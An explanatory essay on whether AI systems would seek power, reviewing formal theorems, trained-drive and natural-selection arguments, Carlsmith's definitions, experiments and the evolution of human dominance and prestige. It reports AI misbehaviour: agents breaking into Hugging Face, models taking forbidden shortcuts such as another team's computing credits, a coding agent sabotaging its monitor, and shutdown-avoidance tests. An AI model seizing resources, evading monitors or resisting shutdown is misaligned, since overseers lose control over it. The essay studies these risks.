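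Turner and colleagues listed Zador and LeCun's article among works suggesting that people may fear power-seeking AI because they imagine it to be like themselves. The team's theorems are a response to this objection because they depend on the layout of the environment, not on anything about human beings.

### What the theorems leave open

An agent could avoid shutdown without trying to take over the world. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that agents that care enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. Thorstad objects that an agent with more power in their sense is only better able to achieve its goals, which could include helping people or saving whales. Whether it would disempower humanity depends on what those goals are.

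He also questions what counting reward functions can show. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. The second theorem now implies that most reward functions favour Dreamland. In the junction example, giving the robot three ways of being off, facing north, south or east, would put three of the five final places on the left, and going left would be best in 60% of cases. Nobody believes that designers can make AI safe with this trick. The alternative is that a sensible agent would treat all the ways of being off as much the same, in which case the number of states on each side is a poor guide to what it will do.

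A related objection is that the way an agent gets its goals makes some goals more likely than others. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but he could not easily have ended up with it, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would not make him any more likely to be a criminal. Similarly, designers train an AI system on particular material for particular purposes, rather than picking its goals at random from all the possible ones.

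These objections are strong against the theorems as predictions about AI, but they do not affect the coffee robot argument, which starts from a known goal and involves no counting. Thorstad answers such arguments by denying that advanced systems would have such crude goals. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan. It is weaker evidence about what an agent would do during a task, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July could presumably also have explained why break-ins are wrong.

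Gallow tests the convergence thesis more directly. He imagines a superintelligent agent named Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and asks what she would choose. In a one-off choice between any two actions, neither is more likely to suit her. Gallow lets Sia care about how she reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself, which explains the apparent conflict with the result for the junction. If she wants to calculate the digits of pi, for example, she may not want to spend time conquering humanity first. If her only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, she would be foolish to stop and gather resources on the way.

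Gallow does find three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires, and to make choices that lead to more choices later. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

The bias towards more choices comes closest to a preference for power, but Gallow shows that it can work against survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills her one time in six but offers the same choice again if she lives. Most of her available plans begin with roulette, so if her desires are random, she will probably play. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are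 very unlikely to say either. He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence will probably lead to catastrophe.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. He defines a more powerful position as one from which an agent can bring about a wider range of prospects, where a prospect is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers every prospect that another does and more, an agent with random goals will choose it more often than not. If it extends the range in every direction, as extra money or energy roughly does, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually counts as power in this sense, because a dead agent has only one prospect, which a living agent could normally get by doing nothing.

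Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, however, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. A version of his proof with four equally likely outcomes shows why. One action lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first action, which gives it a probability of 1 of avoiding the disaster, rather than 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a probability of 1/2 of getting that outcome, rather than 1/3. No ranking of the two actions by power would predict both choices.

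The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No agent of the kind Tarsney considers could do better with less, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. So an agent with a good chance of getting it would be tempted, unless trying meant giving up a lot or the agent was already doing well. An agent living among many others of similar strength cannot hope for anything close to absolute power, and by trying to get it, the agent would take great risks and might lose things it values, such as a quiet private life. Nearly everyone alive is in this position, which may be part of why so few people try to rule the world. If so, human restraint would be weak evidence of how an AI system with a real chance of succeeding would behave.

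One agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that any of them could get whatever toppings he asked for. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Agents come into conflict when they want different things and will not give way, because then one can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others cannot stop it. An AI system that wanted much the same things as people, or that deferred to them, could therefore become powerful without disempowering anyone. Tarsney leaves open how likely AI systems are to have such goals.

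The original theorems concern agents that act optimally for some reward function, whereas real systems are trained imperfectly. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. He has since rejected one of the theory's assumptions, that a reward function specifies the goal of the system trained on it. He now argues that rewards change what a system tends to do, but that the system need not end up pursuing reward. A robot rewarded for bringing coffee might end up with the goal of getting coffee onto the desk, earning praise, or controlling the kitchen.

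## The view that selection and training can create a drive for power

Turner suggests that a coffee robot might end up wanting to control the kitchen. This would be a terminal desire for power in a machine whose ancestors never competed for rank. On the trained-drive view, such a desire could arise during training or through competition between AI systems. Both ideas have older counterparts in explanations of human and animal desires.

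### An inherited desire as a record of what paid off

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, argues in *What’s your take on why Approval Reward was selected for* that people want some useful things for their own sake because they plan imperfectly. "Approval Reward" is his name for an inborn pleasure in being liked. A perfect planner would not need curiosity or a dislike of injury, because it could work out when information or caution would help. An inborn desire makes people do the useful thing without having to think of it. People who cannot feel pain, for example, are often careless about hurting themselves, even when they know they will suffer for it later.

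Approval was useful to our ancestors because people who liked a man wanted him around and tended to go along with his plans. Suppose he gains 10 from fitting in with the group on 80 days out of 100 and loses 5 from it on the other 20. If he always wants to fit in, he gains 700 overall. A perfect planner, who fits in only on the 80 good days, gains 800, but a planner who overlooks half of them gains only 400. Planning beats the fixed desire only if the planner spots more than seven in eight of the good days.

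A human drive for rank is some evidence that rank was useful, since natural selection could favour the drive only through its results. But rank was useful for leaving descendants, in small groups and under conditions that have mostly disappeared. AI systems do not compete for mates, which may have been the largest benefit of rank for men. The other benefits carry over better, since an AI system has no use for food but may need money or computing time, and may do better if people and other systems follow its instructions. People also inherited a readiness to submit, as LeCun pointed out, so deference must often have been useful too. Human evolution may therefore be better evidence for seeking rank when one can win it than for seeking rank in general.

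Byrnes does not expect advanced AI to need such desires, because it will plan well enough without them. If he is right, human ambition supports the useful-means view more than the trained-drive view. An AI system could recognise the advantages of rank and pursue it only when it helped. However, Byrnes notes that people plan especially poorly while they are young and still learning, and an AI system early in its training may plan poorly too.

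### How a means becomes an end

People also acquire desires during their lives. John Stuart Mill explained how in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles and is valuable only for what it will buy. Yet many people want to possess money more than they want to spend it, and this desire can keep growing while their desires for the things it buys fade. Mill thought the same happens with power and fame. They bring some immediate pleasure, but he believed their strongest attraction is the "immense aid" they give to people's other wishes. Someone who keeps getting what he wants through power comes to associate power with all of those things, and may end up wanting it more than anything else.

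If Mill is right, the means that serve the most goals are the most likely to become ends. Bostrom expects almost any intelligent agent to pursue these same means.

Mill also held that people desire only happiness, so he described the miser as wanting money as part of his happiness. In *Hedonism*, the philosopher G. E. Moore called this a glaring contradiction. The dispute makes little difference to the comparison with AI, because on either description the miser keeps saving after he has stopped wanting anything money could buy.

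The psychologist Gordon Allport named this process functional autonomy in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, as a tree no longer depends on its seed. A rich banker who once went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea. A businessman who has been secure for years may work until he is ill, and sometimes until he is poor again, to carry on his plans. The businessman is better evidence of a terminal motive because he keeps working even when it loses him money, although he may also be working for admiration.

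Allport supported his everyday examples with experiments. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often kept it when they were full. Others went on using a long route to a goal for a time after they had learned a short one. One researcher twice irritated rats' ears with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still cleaning their ears very often, though a microscope showed no irritation. But a habit is weak evidence of a desire, and Mill had observed that people do some things from habit that they no longer want to do. Allport also accepted that simple learned responses usually die out. A dog that salivates at a bell will eventually stop if food never follows.

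### Learned value in a machine

Many reinforcement-learning systems assign each situation a value, which is an estimate of the reward still to come. Suppose that a robot has to fetch a key before it can get into the kitchen and deliver coffee. It receives a reward of 1 for the delivery and nothing for the key. After each step, it moves its estimate for the situation it has just left halfway towards a target, which is the reward it received plus 0.9 times the value of the new situation. The 0.9 makes later rewards count for less. Each delivery therefore changes the two estimates as follows:

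V(start) ← V(start) + 0.5 × (0.9 × V(key) − V(start))

V(key) ← V(key) + 0.5 × (1 − V(key))

| Deliveries so far | Value of starting | Value of having the key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Very many | 0.9 | 1 |

The key has never brought any reward, yet the robot ends up valuing it as highly as a delivery. Its interest in the key is still purely instrumental, not terminal. If someone removes the coffee machine and the robot keeps learning, the key's value halves on every trip and falls below 0.001 after ten, much as the dog's response to the bell dies out. If someone leaves the kitchen open, a robot that discovers this will ignore the key, because going straight in is worth 1 and fetching the key first is worth 0.9.

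The result changes if engineers switch off learning before they put the robot to work. The key's value then stays at 1, even in a building where it opens nothing, and the robot may keep collecting keys as Mill's miser collects money. Collecting them would still rest on a mistake about what keys lead to, and a robot that could reason about doors might correct it.

A real desire for the key could also survive training. A robot that wanted only the key would stop once it had it and would never earn the reward. But a robot that wanted both the key and the coffee would earn as much as one that wanted only the coffee, so the rewards could not correct the extra desire. Training in kitchens that were sometimes open would expose it, because the robot would waste time on a key it did not need. A desire for control over people and resources might be harder to expose this way, because control helps with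 more tasks than a key does. None of this makes the extra desire likely, but a developer could not rule it out just because the robot always delivers the coffee.

### Hendrycks on competition between AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition could make AI systems selfish even if most developers wanted the opposite. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. These conditions do not require genes, so they can also apply to AI. AI systems differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new systems by modifying or imitating old ones, and customers adopt some systems more than others.

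Hendrycks imagines two AI systems, one easy to deactivate and the other so tied into daily operations that removing it would be a nuisance. Suppose companies keep 90% of the first kind and 95% of the second each time they review their software. If the two start equally common, the second will be about three times as common after 20 reviews, even though neither has tried to survive.

Hendrycks expects power-seeking to spread in a similar way. An agent with more influence and resources does more for its owner, so the owner keeps it and competitors copy it. An agent told only to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to do better. If a careful developer refuses to sell such agents, a less careful one can take its customers. He adds that AI generations could eventually last minutes, which would leave plenty of time for selection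 to work.

By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps a system spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. An AI that puts someone out of work would often count. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts an AI that helps people build systems that are more intelligent but less well understood. Selection for this kind of selfishness need not create a desire for power. The system that is hard to remove spreads because of its position in the company. A drive would develop only if a disposition to seek control helped systems spread and developers passed it on to later systems, as genes pass on an animal's urge to fight for rank.

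### Boudry and Friederich on breeding

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding, Boudry's usual comparison, meets them too. In the wild, an animal that grabs resources for itself tends to leave more offspring, whereas a dog that attacks people usually leaves none. Hendrycks considers the difference between natural and artificial selection unimportant in theory. Boudry and Friederich agree that evolution occurs in both cases, but they think the difference determines which traits spread.

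They judge domestication by who controls reproduction. House cats mostly choose their own mates, so they are only partly domesticated. By this test, current AI systems are domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Companies also borrow ideas from each other and redesign systems from scratch, which leaves less room for the long accumulation of small inherited changes that shapes an animal's instincts.

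People have bred some dogs for fighting rather than gentleness, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. But Boudry argues in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that even a hostile state would not want weapons with aims of their own, because such weapons could turn on their makers.

Hendrycks worries that competition will stop developers from selecting for the traits they want. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite competition, because customers, regulators and courts punished unsafe companies. For example, the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor and that engineers understand it less well. On the second point, they observe that although breeders produced some poisonous potatoes,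 they managed for centuries without understanding genetics.

As the potatoes show, breeders can select only for what they can detect. An airline cannot hide a crash, but an AI system's disposition to seek control may not show until the system has an opportunity to act on it. As Hendrycks notes, a system that only appears useful can also sell well.

An AI system that understood how developers were choosing between systems might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would have to be selfish already, so the hiding cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good reply to the claim that selection creates the motive, but it does not address cases where the motive came from training, or where the system has some other goal and hides its plans so that people will not change that goal. They deliberately leave instrumental convergence out of their paper, so they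 do not answer the useful-means view.

Boudry and Friederich do think the danger would return if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves with variations and competing for computing time and money without human supervision. This could happen by accident or on purpose. They illustrate it with Robotic Park, an imaginary walled jungle from a book by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, where millions of robots fight for control of the factory that builds their successors. An AI system that designed its own successors would also have escaped human control, but Boudry and Friederich see no reason why its choices would favour selfishness as blind selection does.

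The two philosophers began with different views. According to Boudry, Friederich now worries less that evolution will produce selfish AI, though he still worries about other dangers, and Boudry himself takes the evolutionary danger more seriously than before.

### Byrnes on the missing social drives

Byrnes thinks the human desire for status comes from a specific part of the brain's reward system. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he describes the brain as having a reward function with dozens of inborn terms, such as that pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. Another term, Approval Reward, applies when two people are paying attention to each other, and makes each feel good when the other is pleased and bad when the other is displeased. Imagining the other person's reaction has a similar effect, so people take pride in behaving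 well when nobody is watching. Byrnes thinks the same mechanism leads people to follow rules and avoid blame. He attributes it to a few hypothetical groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain.

A reinforcement-learning system also has a reward function, but programmers write it. It will contain nothing like Approval Reward unless they put it there, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to do that. If they rewarded a robot whenever they noticed it following a rule, he thinks it would learn to want them to notice and would be willing to deceive them. Language models are a partial exception, because they imitate people who have the drive.

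Byrnes agrees with LeCun and Pinker that AI could lack the human desire for status, but he finds this alarming. He thinks the mechanism behind this desire also makes people care whether others approve of their plans. He expects a capable planner without that mechanism to seek power ruthlessly whenever power would help it achieve its goals, because others' disapproval would give it no reason to hold back.

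In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers giving AI some of these drives while leaving out status-seeking and pleasure in an enemy's suffering. But by his account, status-seeking and pride in good behaviour come from the same reward. In an argument he stages between a pessimist and an optimist, the pessimist warns that a superintelligent system that wanted admiration could brainwash people into adoring it. The optimist replies that pride does not require a real audience, since some people care how they would look to a cartoon character, whom they cannot brainwash. Byrnes was long undecided about how serious the problem is. If the pessimist is right, developers could create a dangerous desire for status while trying to make a machine kind.

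## Why motives for power and power-seeking behaviour must be kept apart

Some of the disagreement about whether AI would seek power comes from the word "power-seeking", which people use for at least three different things:

- A terminal desire for power. A man may long to be mayor all his life and never stand, because he dreads public speaking.
- A readiness to seek power when it would help with something else. The woman who wants a lower speed limit may be willing to run for mayor but never do it, because the council looks likely to pass the limit anyway.
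- Behaviour that tends to increase power. A clerk who misreads a memo and collects every key in the town hall gains some control over the building, though he neither wants it nor has any use for it.

Writers who worry about AI power-seeking usually mean the readiness or the behaviour. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, describes a system that runs a company's supply chain and gathers resources because they make the supply chain more efficient, without wanting power "in a human sense". Crawford (2023), a sceptic about the danger, wrote that it may be anthropomorphic to credit machines with a "will to power", but he took the instrumental argument seriously because it does not require machines to have such a will.

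Crawford also objected to treating a stated desire as a sign of future behaviour. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had asked language models multiple-choice questions about whether they would pursue great wealth or accept a change to their goals. A model that has learned from human writing may well answer that it wants to survive. As Crawford pointed out, such an answer does not show that the model will secretly plan for its survival while working on something else.

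### Carlsmith's definition

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defined misaligned power-seeking as "active efforts by an AI system to gain and maintain power" that its designers did not intend and that result from a problem with its objectives. Carlsmith imagined a system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but in certain storms its faulty objectives lead it to supply only one. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system is not seeking power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to work out how to supply that one town better, or resisted people who tried to take the grid away from it.

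Carlsmith's definition covers behaviour, but the word "efforts" excludes some behaviour that increases power, such as that of the clerk with the keys, or of the software that, in Hendrycks's argument, spreads because removing it is a nuisance. The system may want power for its own sake or as a means to another goal. If it wanted power for its own sake, its objective would be faulty, so its efforts would still count as power-seeking under the definition. Carlsmith noted that such a desire could arise if power was correlated with good performance in training, but he set this case aside and argued only from the usefulness of power.

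He had separate terms for a system's readiness to seek power. A system is "fully PS-aligned" (PS for power-seeking) if no physically possible input would lead it to seek power in this way. It is "practically PS-aligned" if no input it actually receives leads it to do so. A system could therefore behave perfectly for years and still be ready to seize power in a situation it has not yet met.

Carlsmith used "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents achieve many kinds of objectives, so power is useful almost by definition. He treated whether agents will pursue it as a separate, empirical question.

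### Three inferences that change the meaning

An AI system might seek power without having the human drive for it, because power can be useful for other goals. People buy filing cabinets for the same kind of reason, without any inborn desire for them. In Scientific American, Zador and LeCun argued roughly that AI will not seek power because it lacks the human drive for it. This conclusion follows only if an AI system without the drive would have no other sufficient reason to seek power. LeCun tried to supply that premise in 2019 when he claimed that instrumental subgoals are weak.

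Carlsmith suggested a better version. Evolution often favoured power-seeking, but developers can train against it, so they may be able to remove the readiness along with the drive. The grid system might plan cleverly for its favoured town without ever considering plans that involve gaining power. But it would understand the world well enough to see that power would help, and it would have to keep ignoring this in situations unlike its training. Carlsmith thought this might be easy to train, though it struck him as "a delicate dance".

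The inference "people seek power, so intelligent agents in general do" goes from the behaviour of one species to a readiness to seek power in every intelligent agent. It assumes that people seek power because they are intelligent and have goals, and not because of something peculiar to humans. Carlsmith argues instead from the usefulness of power, so his argument would be the same if humans had never existed.

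He answered the objection that most people are not especially hungry for power by saying that few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If he is right, most people are ready to seek power but seldom do, because gaining power usually requires too much sacrifice. Thorstad thinks this is only part of the explanation, since most people would find ruling the world unappealing even if they could do it. So even with its missing premise supplied, the inference supports only a readiness to gain some power. Thorstad argues that to predict an AI takeover, one would also have to show that AI systems will care far too little about whether they disempower humanity, or will value something else so highly that they accept doing so.

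If people who seek powerful positions are "rarely the smartest", as Zador and LeCun remark, the reason may only be that clever people seldom find power worth the trouble. The remark therefore doesn't show that clever AI will not be power-hungry. Suppose that running her department would advance a mathematician's research by 10 units, while campaigning for the post would set it back by 5. With a 20% chance of winning, her expected gain is 2, less than the 5 she would lose by campaigning, so she doesn't stand. If her chance were 90%, her expected gain would be 9 and she would stand, although she would be no less clever and would want the same things.

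Most clever people live among rivals of similar strength, so their odds of gaining power are probably poor, but a system far more capable than anyone around it might have better odds. To argue from clever people who never ran for office that such a system wouldn't seek power, one needs the further premise that intelligence itself makes an agent less willing to take power, even when power is useful and easy to get. Examples of such people can't establish that premise.

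### What human ambition is evidence for

If an evolved drive would make people seek power anyway, their seeking it is weak evidence for instrumental convergence. The calculation below uses invented numbers to show how weak.

Suppose an evolved drive is enough to make 90% of people seek power. Suppose also that if convergence holds, half of all people would seek power because it helps with their other goals, even if they had no desire for power itself, and that if convergence fails, nobody would seek it for that reason. Finally, suppose that having the drive does not affect how a person reasons about means. Then 90% of people seek power if convergence fails, and 95% do if it holds, because half of the remaining 10% seek power to help with their other goals.

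So when an observer sees a randomly chosen person seek power, this is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, times as likely if convergence holds. Someone who started out 50% confident in convergence should now be about 51% confident. The result is very different for groups in which fewer people have the drive:

| Share of the group with the drive | Share seeking power if convergence holds | Share seeking power if it fails | Ratio | 50% confidence becomes |
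|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10% | 55% | 10% | 5.5 | 85% |

The most useful people to study are therefore those who seek power despite caring little for status or control. Researchers have to identify them by something other than their record of seeking power, or the reasoning becomes circular. Surveying more of the general population would not help much. A large survey could distinguish 95% from 90%, but the difference would be informative only if we already knew that the drive accounts for 90%, and nobody knows the figure that precisely.

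People who pass up power also provide evidence about convergence. In this example, people in either group are half as likely to pass it up if convergence holds (5% against 10% in the top row, and 45% against 90% in the bottom one). Seeing someone do so should lower confidence in convergence from 50% to about 33%. But this assumes that power would have been useful to the person and worth what they would have had to give up. That was not true of the mathematician with a 20% chance of winning, so her staying at her desk is no evidence against convergence.

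### Behaviour that would tell the motives apart

To find out which motive someone has, an observer needs a situation in which the two motives lead to different behaviour. Bertrand Russell's test, a conflict between holding office and achieving the goal, is one such situation. There are others:

| Situation | Someone who wants power as a means | Someone who wants power for itself |
|---|---|---|
| She achieves her goal | Stops, and gives power up if keeping it costs anything | Carries on |
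| Power becomes more expensive | Stops when it costs more than it adds to the goal | May pay more than the goal is worth |
| Power no longer helps with the goal | Loses interest | Still seeks it |
| Nobody will know who holds the power | Does not mind, unless a reputation helps with the goal | Does not mind if she enjoys control, but loses interest if she wants admiration |
| Someone else could serve the goal better | Hands over | Holds on |

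Any of these signs can mislead. A mayor who has lowered the speed limit may stay in office because she expects her successor to raise it again. A person can also keep seeking something useless out of habit, or because she has not noticed it is useless.

With AI systems, researchers can make power-seeking behaviour useless for the task and check whether it persists. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models realistic computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking cloud-computing credits from another team. When the rules allowed the shortcut, the models took it in about 8% of runs if it helped and about 0.5% if it did not. This is roughly what we would expect if the motive were instrumental. The researchers point out that the result does not confirm the instrumental convergence thesis, because a shortcut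 that helps with one task may be useless for most other goals.

An earlier experiment at OpenAI is harder to interpret. Two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek, with rewards only for hiding and finding, and the hiders learned to grab ramps and lock them in place. Carlsmith cited this as a rudimentary case of acquiring resources. Crawford objected that the hiders had left the ramps alone until the seekers learned to use them to get over walls. This counts against a general appetite for resources, but it is also what we would expect if the hiders secured ramps purely as a means to stay hidden. Matching the trained hiders against seekers that cannot use ramps could tell us more, by showing whether the hiders still lock the ramps away.

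Some agents keep responding to things that have become useless. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent reliably fetched a key when a locked door stood between it and its goal. When the researchers removed the door, the key still changed the agent's route. Thorstad cites a more striking case, in which an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored chests when keys were plentiful. He thinks language models are less likely to do this because they can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. Either agent might have valued keys for their own sake, or might only have learned an association that training never corrected.

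Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested shutdown avoidance in a similar way. Language models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points, but choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as a period of shutdown or a risk of deletion. A model might avoid shutdown only to earn points in later rounds, so the team told the models that this was the final round. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose almost exactly as before, which counts against the instrumental explanation.

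The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 seemed to support it in one category, where the model's aversion to losing some of its abilities was no longer statistically significant in the final round. But the estimated effect shrank only from 0.20 to 0.16, and the final-round test used a fifth as many trials, which could account for most of the change. A persistent aversion also wouldn't prove that a model wants to survive for its own sake, since safety training might have produced the aversion. Mikaelson and colleagues detected no trade-off in just over half of the combinations of model and penalty or reward.

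### The same act with different remedies

Suppose two AI agents each take over a neighbouring team's computers without permission. One does it because its own machine is too slow to meet a deadline, and the other because it likes having computers under its control. A faster machine or a later deadline would stop the first agent but not the second.

Behaviour that looks like power-seeking can also occur without a motive for power. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?*, imagine a company that catches its coding agent putting a bug into the program that monitors it. The agent may be scheming, or it may have made a mistake out of confusion. The company has to respond in either case, but clearer instructions might help only if the agent was confused. *Model Incrimination* likewise concludes that behaviour alone cannot establish that a model is misaligned.

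In a later essay, Carlsmith distinguished between shaping an AI system's motivations and shaping its options. Societies do both to prevent crime, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it difficult. He also admitted that he had left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. Whether a system with some incentive to seek power will do so also depends on how likely it is to succeed, what happens if it fails, what it would have to do along the way, how good its best alternative is, and how much time it has. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, may not have time to benefit from hacking into more computers.

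Improving the alternative should work particularly well against an instrumental motive, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found some evidence that it does. When they blocked the official procedure, so that the models could finish the job only by taking a forbidden shortcut, the models took it in 37 of 210 runs, up from 4. They then repeated some of the blocked tasks with two Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Giving the models an approved way to report the obstacle reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did reminding them of the rules. These numbers are small, but a way to report obstacles would probably not help much if the models took the shortcut out of a desire to control things.

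The motive also affects how long the behaviour lasts and how easy it is to notice. An agent that takes control to finish a single job has no further use for it once the job is done, whereas one that wants control for its own sake has no such stopping point. However, the agent that wants control for its own sake may reveal its motive sooner by keeping things its task doesn't require. An agent with a purely instrumental motive might show no interest in power until power would help it achieve its goal.

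## Dominance and prestige in human evolution

Anyone who explains human power-seeking by an evolved drive has to show how wanting rank could have helped human ancestors reproduce. In Henrich and Gil-White's theory, dominance, which works through fear, is a route to rank that people share with many other animals. Prestige, which works through respect, is a second route that probably arose only once people relied on learning from one another.

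### Why the weaker side gives way

When animals want the same food, one often gives way without a fight. *Dominance in Humans* (Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, 2022) explains this with the Hawk-Dove game, a model from evolutionary biology. In the game, two animals want the same food, and each is either willing to fight for all of it or peaceful. Two peaceful animals share the food. If only one is willing to fight, it takes everything and neither gets hurt.

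Suppose the food is worth 10 to either animal, the injuries from losing a fight count as -20, and the larger animal would win 80% of the time.

| What happens | Larger animal | Smaller animal |
|---|---|---|
| They fight | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −14 |
| The smaller one gives way | 10 | 0 |

Both animals do better if the smaller one gives way. Against an opponent that is willing to fight, the smaller animal should fight only if it values the food at more than 80, as a starving animal might.

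Giving way can be the better strategy even when neither animal is stronger. If each wins half the time, a fight leaves each of them 5 worse off on average. Suppose every animal fights when it reaches the food first and gives way when it arrives second. An animal that is first half the time then gains 5 on average. One that always fought would average 2.5, because it would gain 10 when first and lose 5 when second. One that was always peaceful would also average 2.5, because it would share the food when first and get nothing when second. Neither habit could spread, so natural selection can preserve an arbitrary rule such as "first come, first served".

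In real groups, size, age, inherited position or the result of an earlier fight can also settle who gives way. When the same animals keep yielding to the same others, the group has a stable rank order, and those at the top get more food and more chances to mate. Selection then favours both traits that help an animal rise in rank and the ability to tell when to submit.

Zeng and colleagues think that humans inherited this psychology from ancestors they share with chimpanzees and bonobos. Babies under a year old expect a larger individual to get its way over a smaller one, and they expect A to dominate C if A dominates B and B dominates C. These findings show only that babies can predict who will win, which they could do without wanting to win themselves. Children form rank orders in their playgroups from about the age of two. Physical aggression is most common at two or three and declines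 from four or five, as children learn local rules and control their tempers better.

### Why people defer to the skilled

People can defer to someone they do not fear, as when a climbing club lets its best route-finder choose the route. Henrich and Gil-White, in *The evolution of prestige* (2001), explain this deference through learning. Copying a good hunter is usually easier than learning to track game by trial and error, so natural selection favoured people who could judge who was worth copying. But good hunters were scarce, and they could refuse to spend the time with learners that close copying required. Learners therefore offered them praise, favours and a readiness to do as they wished in return for their company. Selection came to favour an inclination to ingratiate oneself with skilled people.

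Newcomers could then use this deference to decide more quickly whom to learn from. A boy who has just joined a camp may need months to find out who hunts best, but he can soon see whom the others listen to. People thus came to prefer learning from those who were already popular.

The expert also gains, because he keeps his knowledge after sharing it and may get help, allies and a better choice of mates in return. Von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, include a desire for status among the traits that can increase reproduction in this way. Selection could therefore have favoured wanting deference as well as giving it.

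This exchange leaves both sides better off than if they had never met. In the Hawk-Dove game, by contrast, the smaller animal avoids a fight by giving way, but it would do better if the larger one were not there.

The theory assumes that prestigious people tend to be good at something worth learning. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) found mixed evidence for this. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men with a reputation as good hunters shot more accurately, could pull stronger bows and knew more animal calls, but did not have sharper eyesight. Among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, good hunters received more respect but had no more influence at village meetings, where schooling and fluent Spanish mattered more.

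Another Tsimane study found no link between prestige and knowledge of medicinal plants. Jiménez and Mesoudi object that the study confused prestige with power, because it asked villagers to name important men and they mostly named office-holders.

### Rank in groups of strangers

Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013), in *Two Ways to the Top*, tested whether both routes, dominance and prestige, work within the same group. They put 191 Canadian students into 36 single-sex groups of four to six strangers. Each student privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. The group then had 20 minutes to agree on a ranking, and every member would earn $5 if the group scored high.

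Afterwards, the students rated one another from 1 to 7 on statements about dominance, such as "I am afraid of him/her", and prestige, such as "I respect and admire him/her". They also rated one another's influence, and two outside observers rated each student's influence from video. As a behavioural measure of influence, the researchers calculated how closely the group's ranking matched each member's private ranking. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

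| Measure of influence | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by other members | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Ratings by outside observers | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Closeness of the group's ranking to the student's own | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Students who scored high on either dominance or prestige had more influence by every measure, and the results were almost the same for men and women. The two qualities were unrelated. Members tended to like prestigious students (0.73) but not dominant ones (−0.06), so dominant students did not get their influence by being popular.

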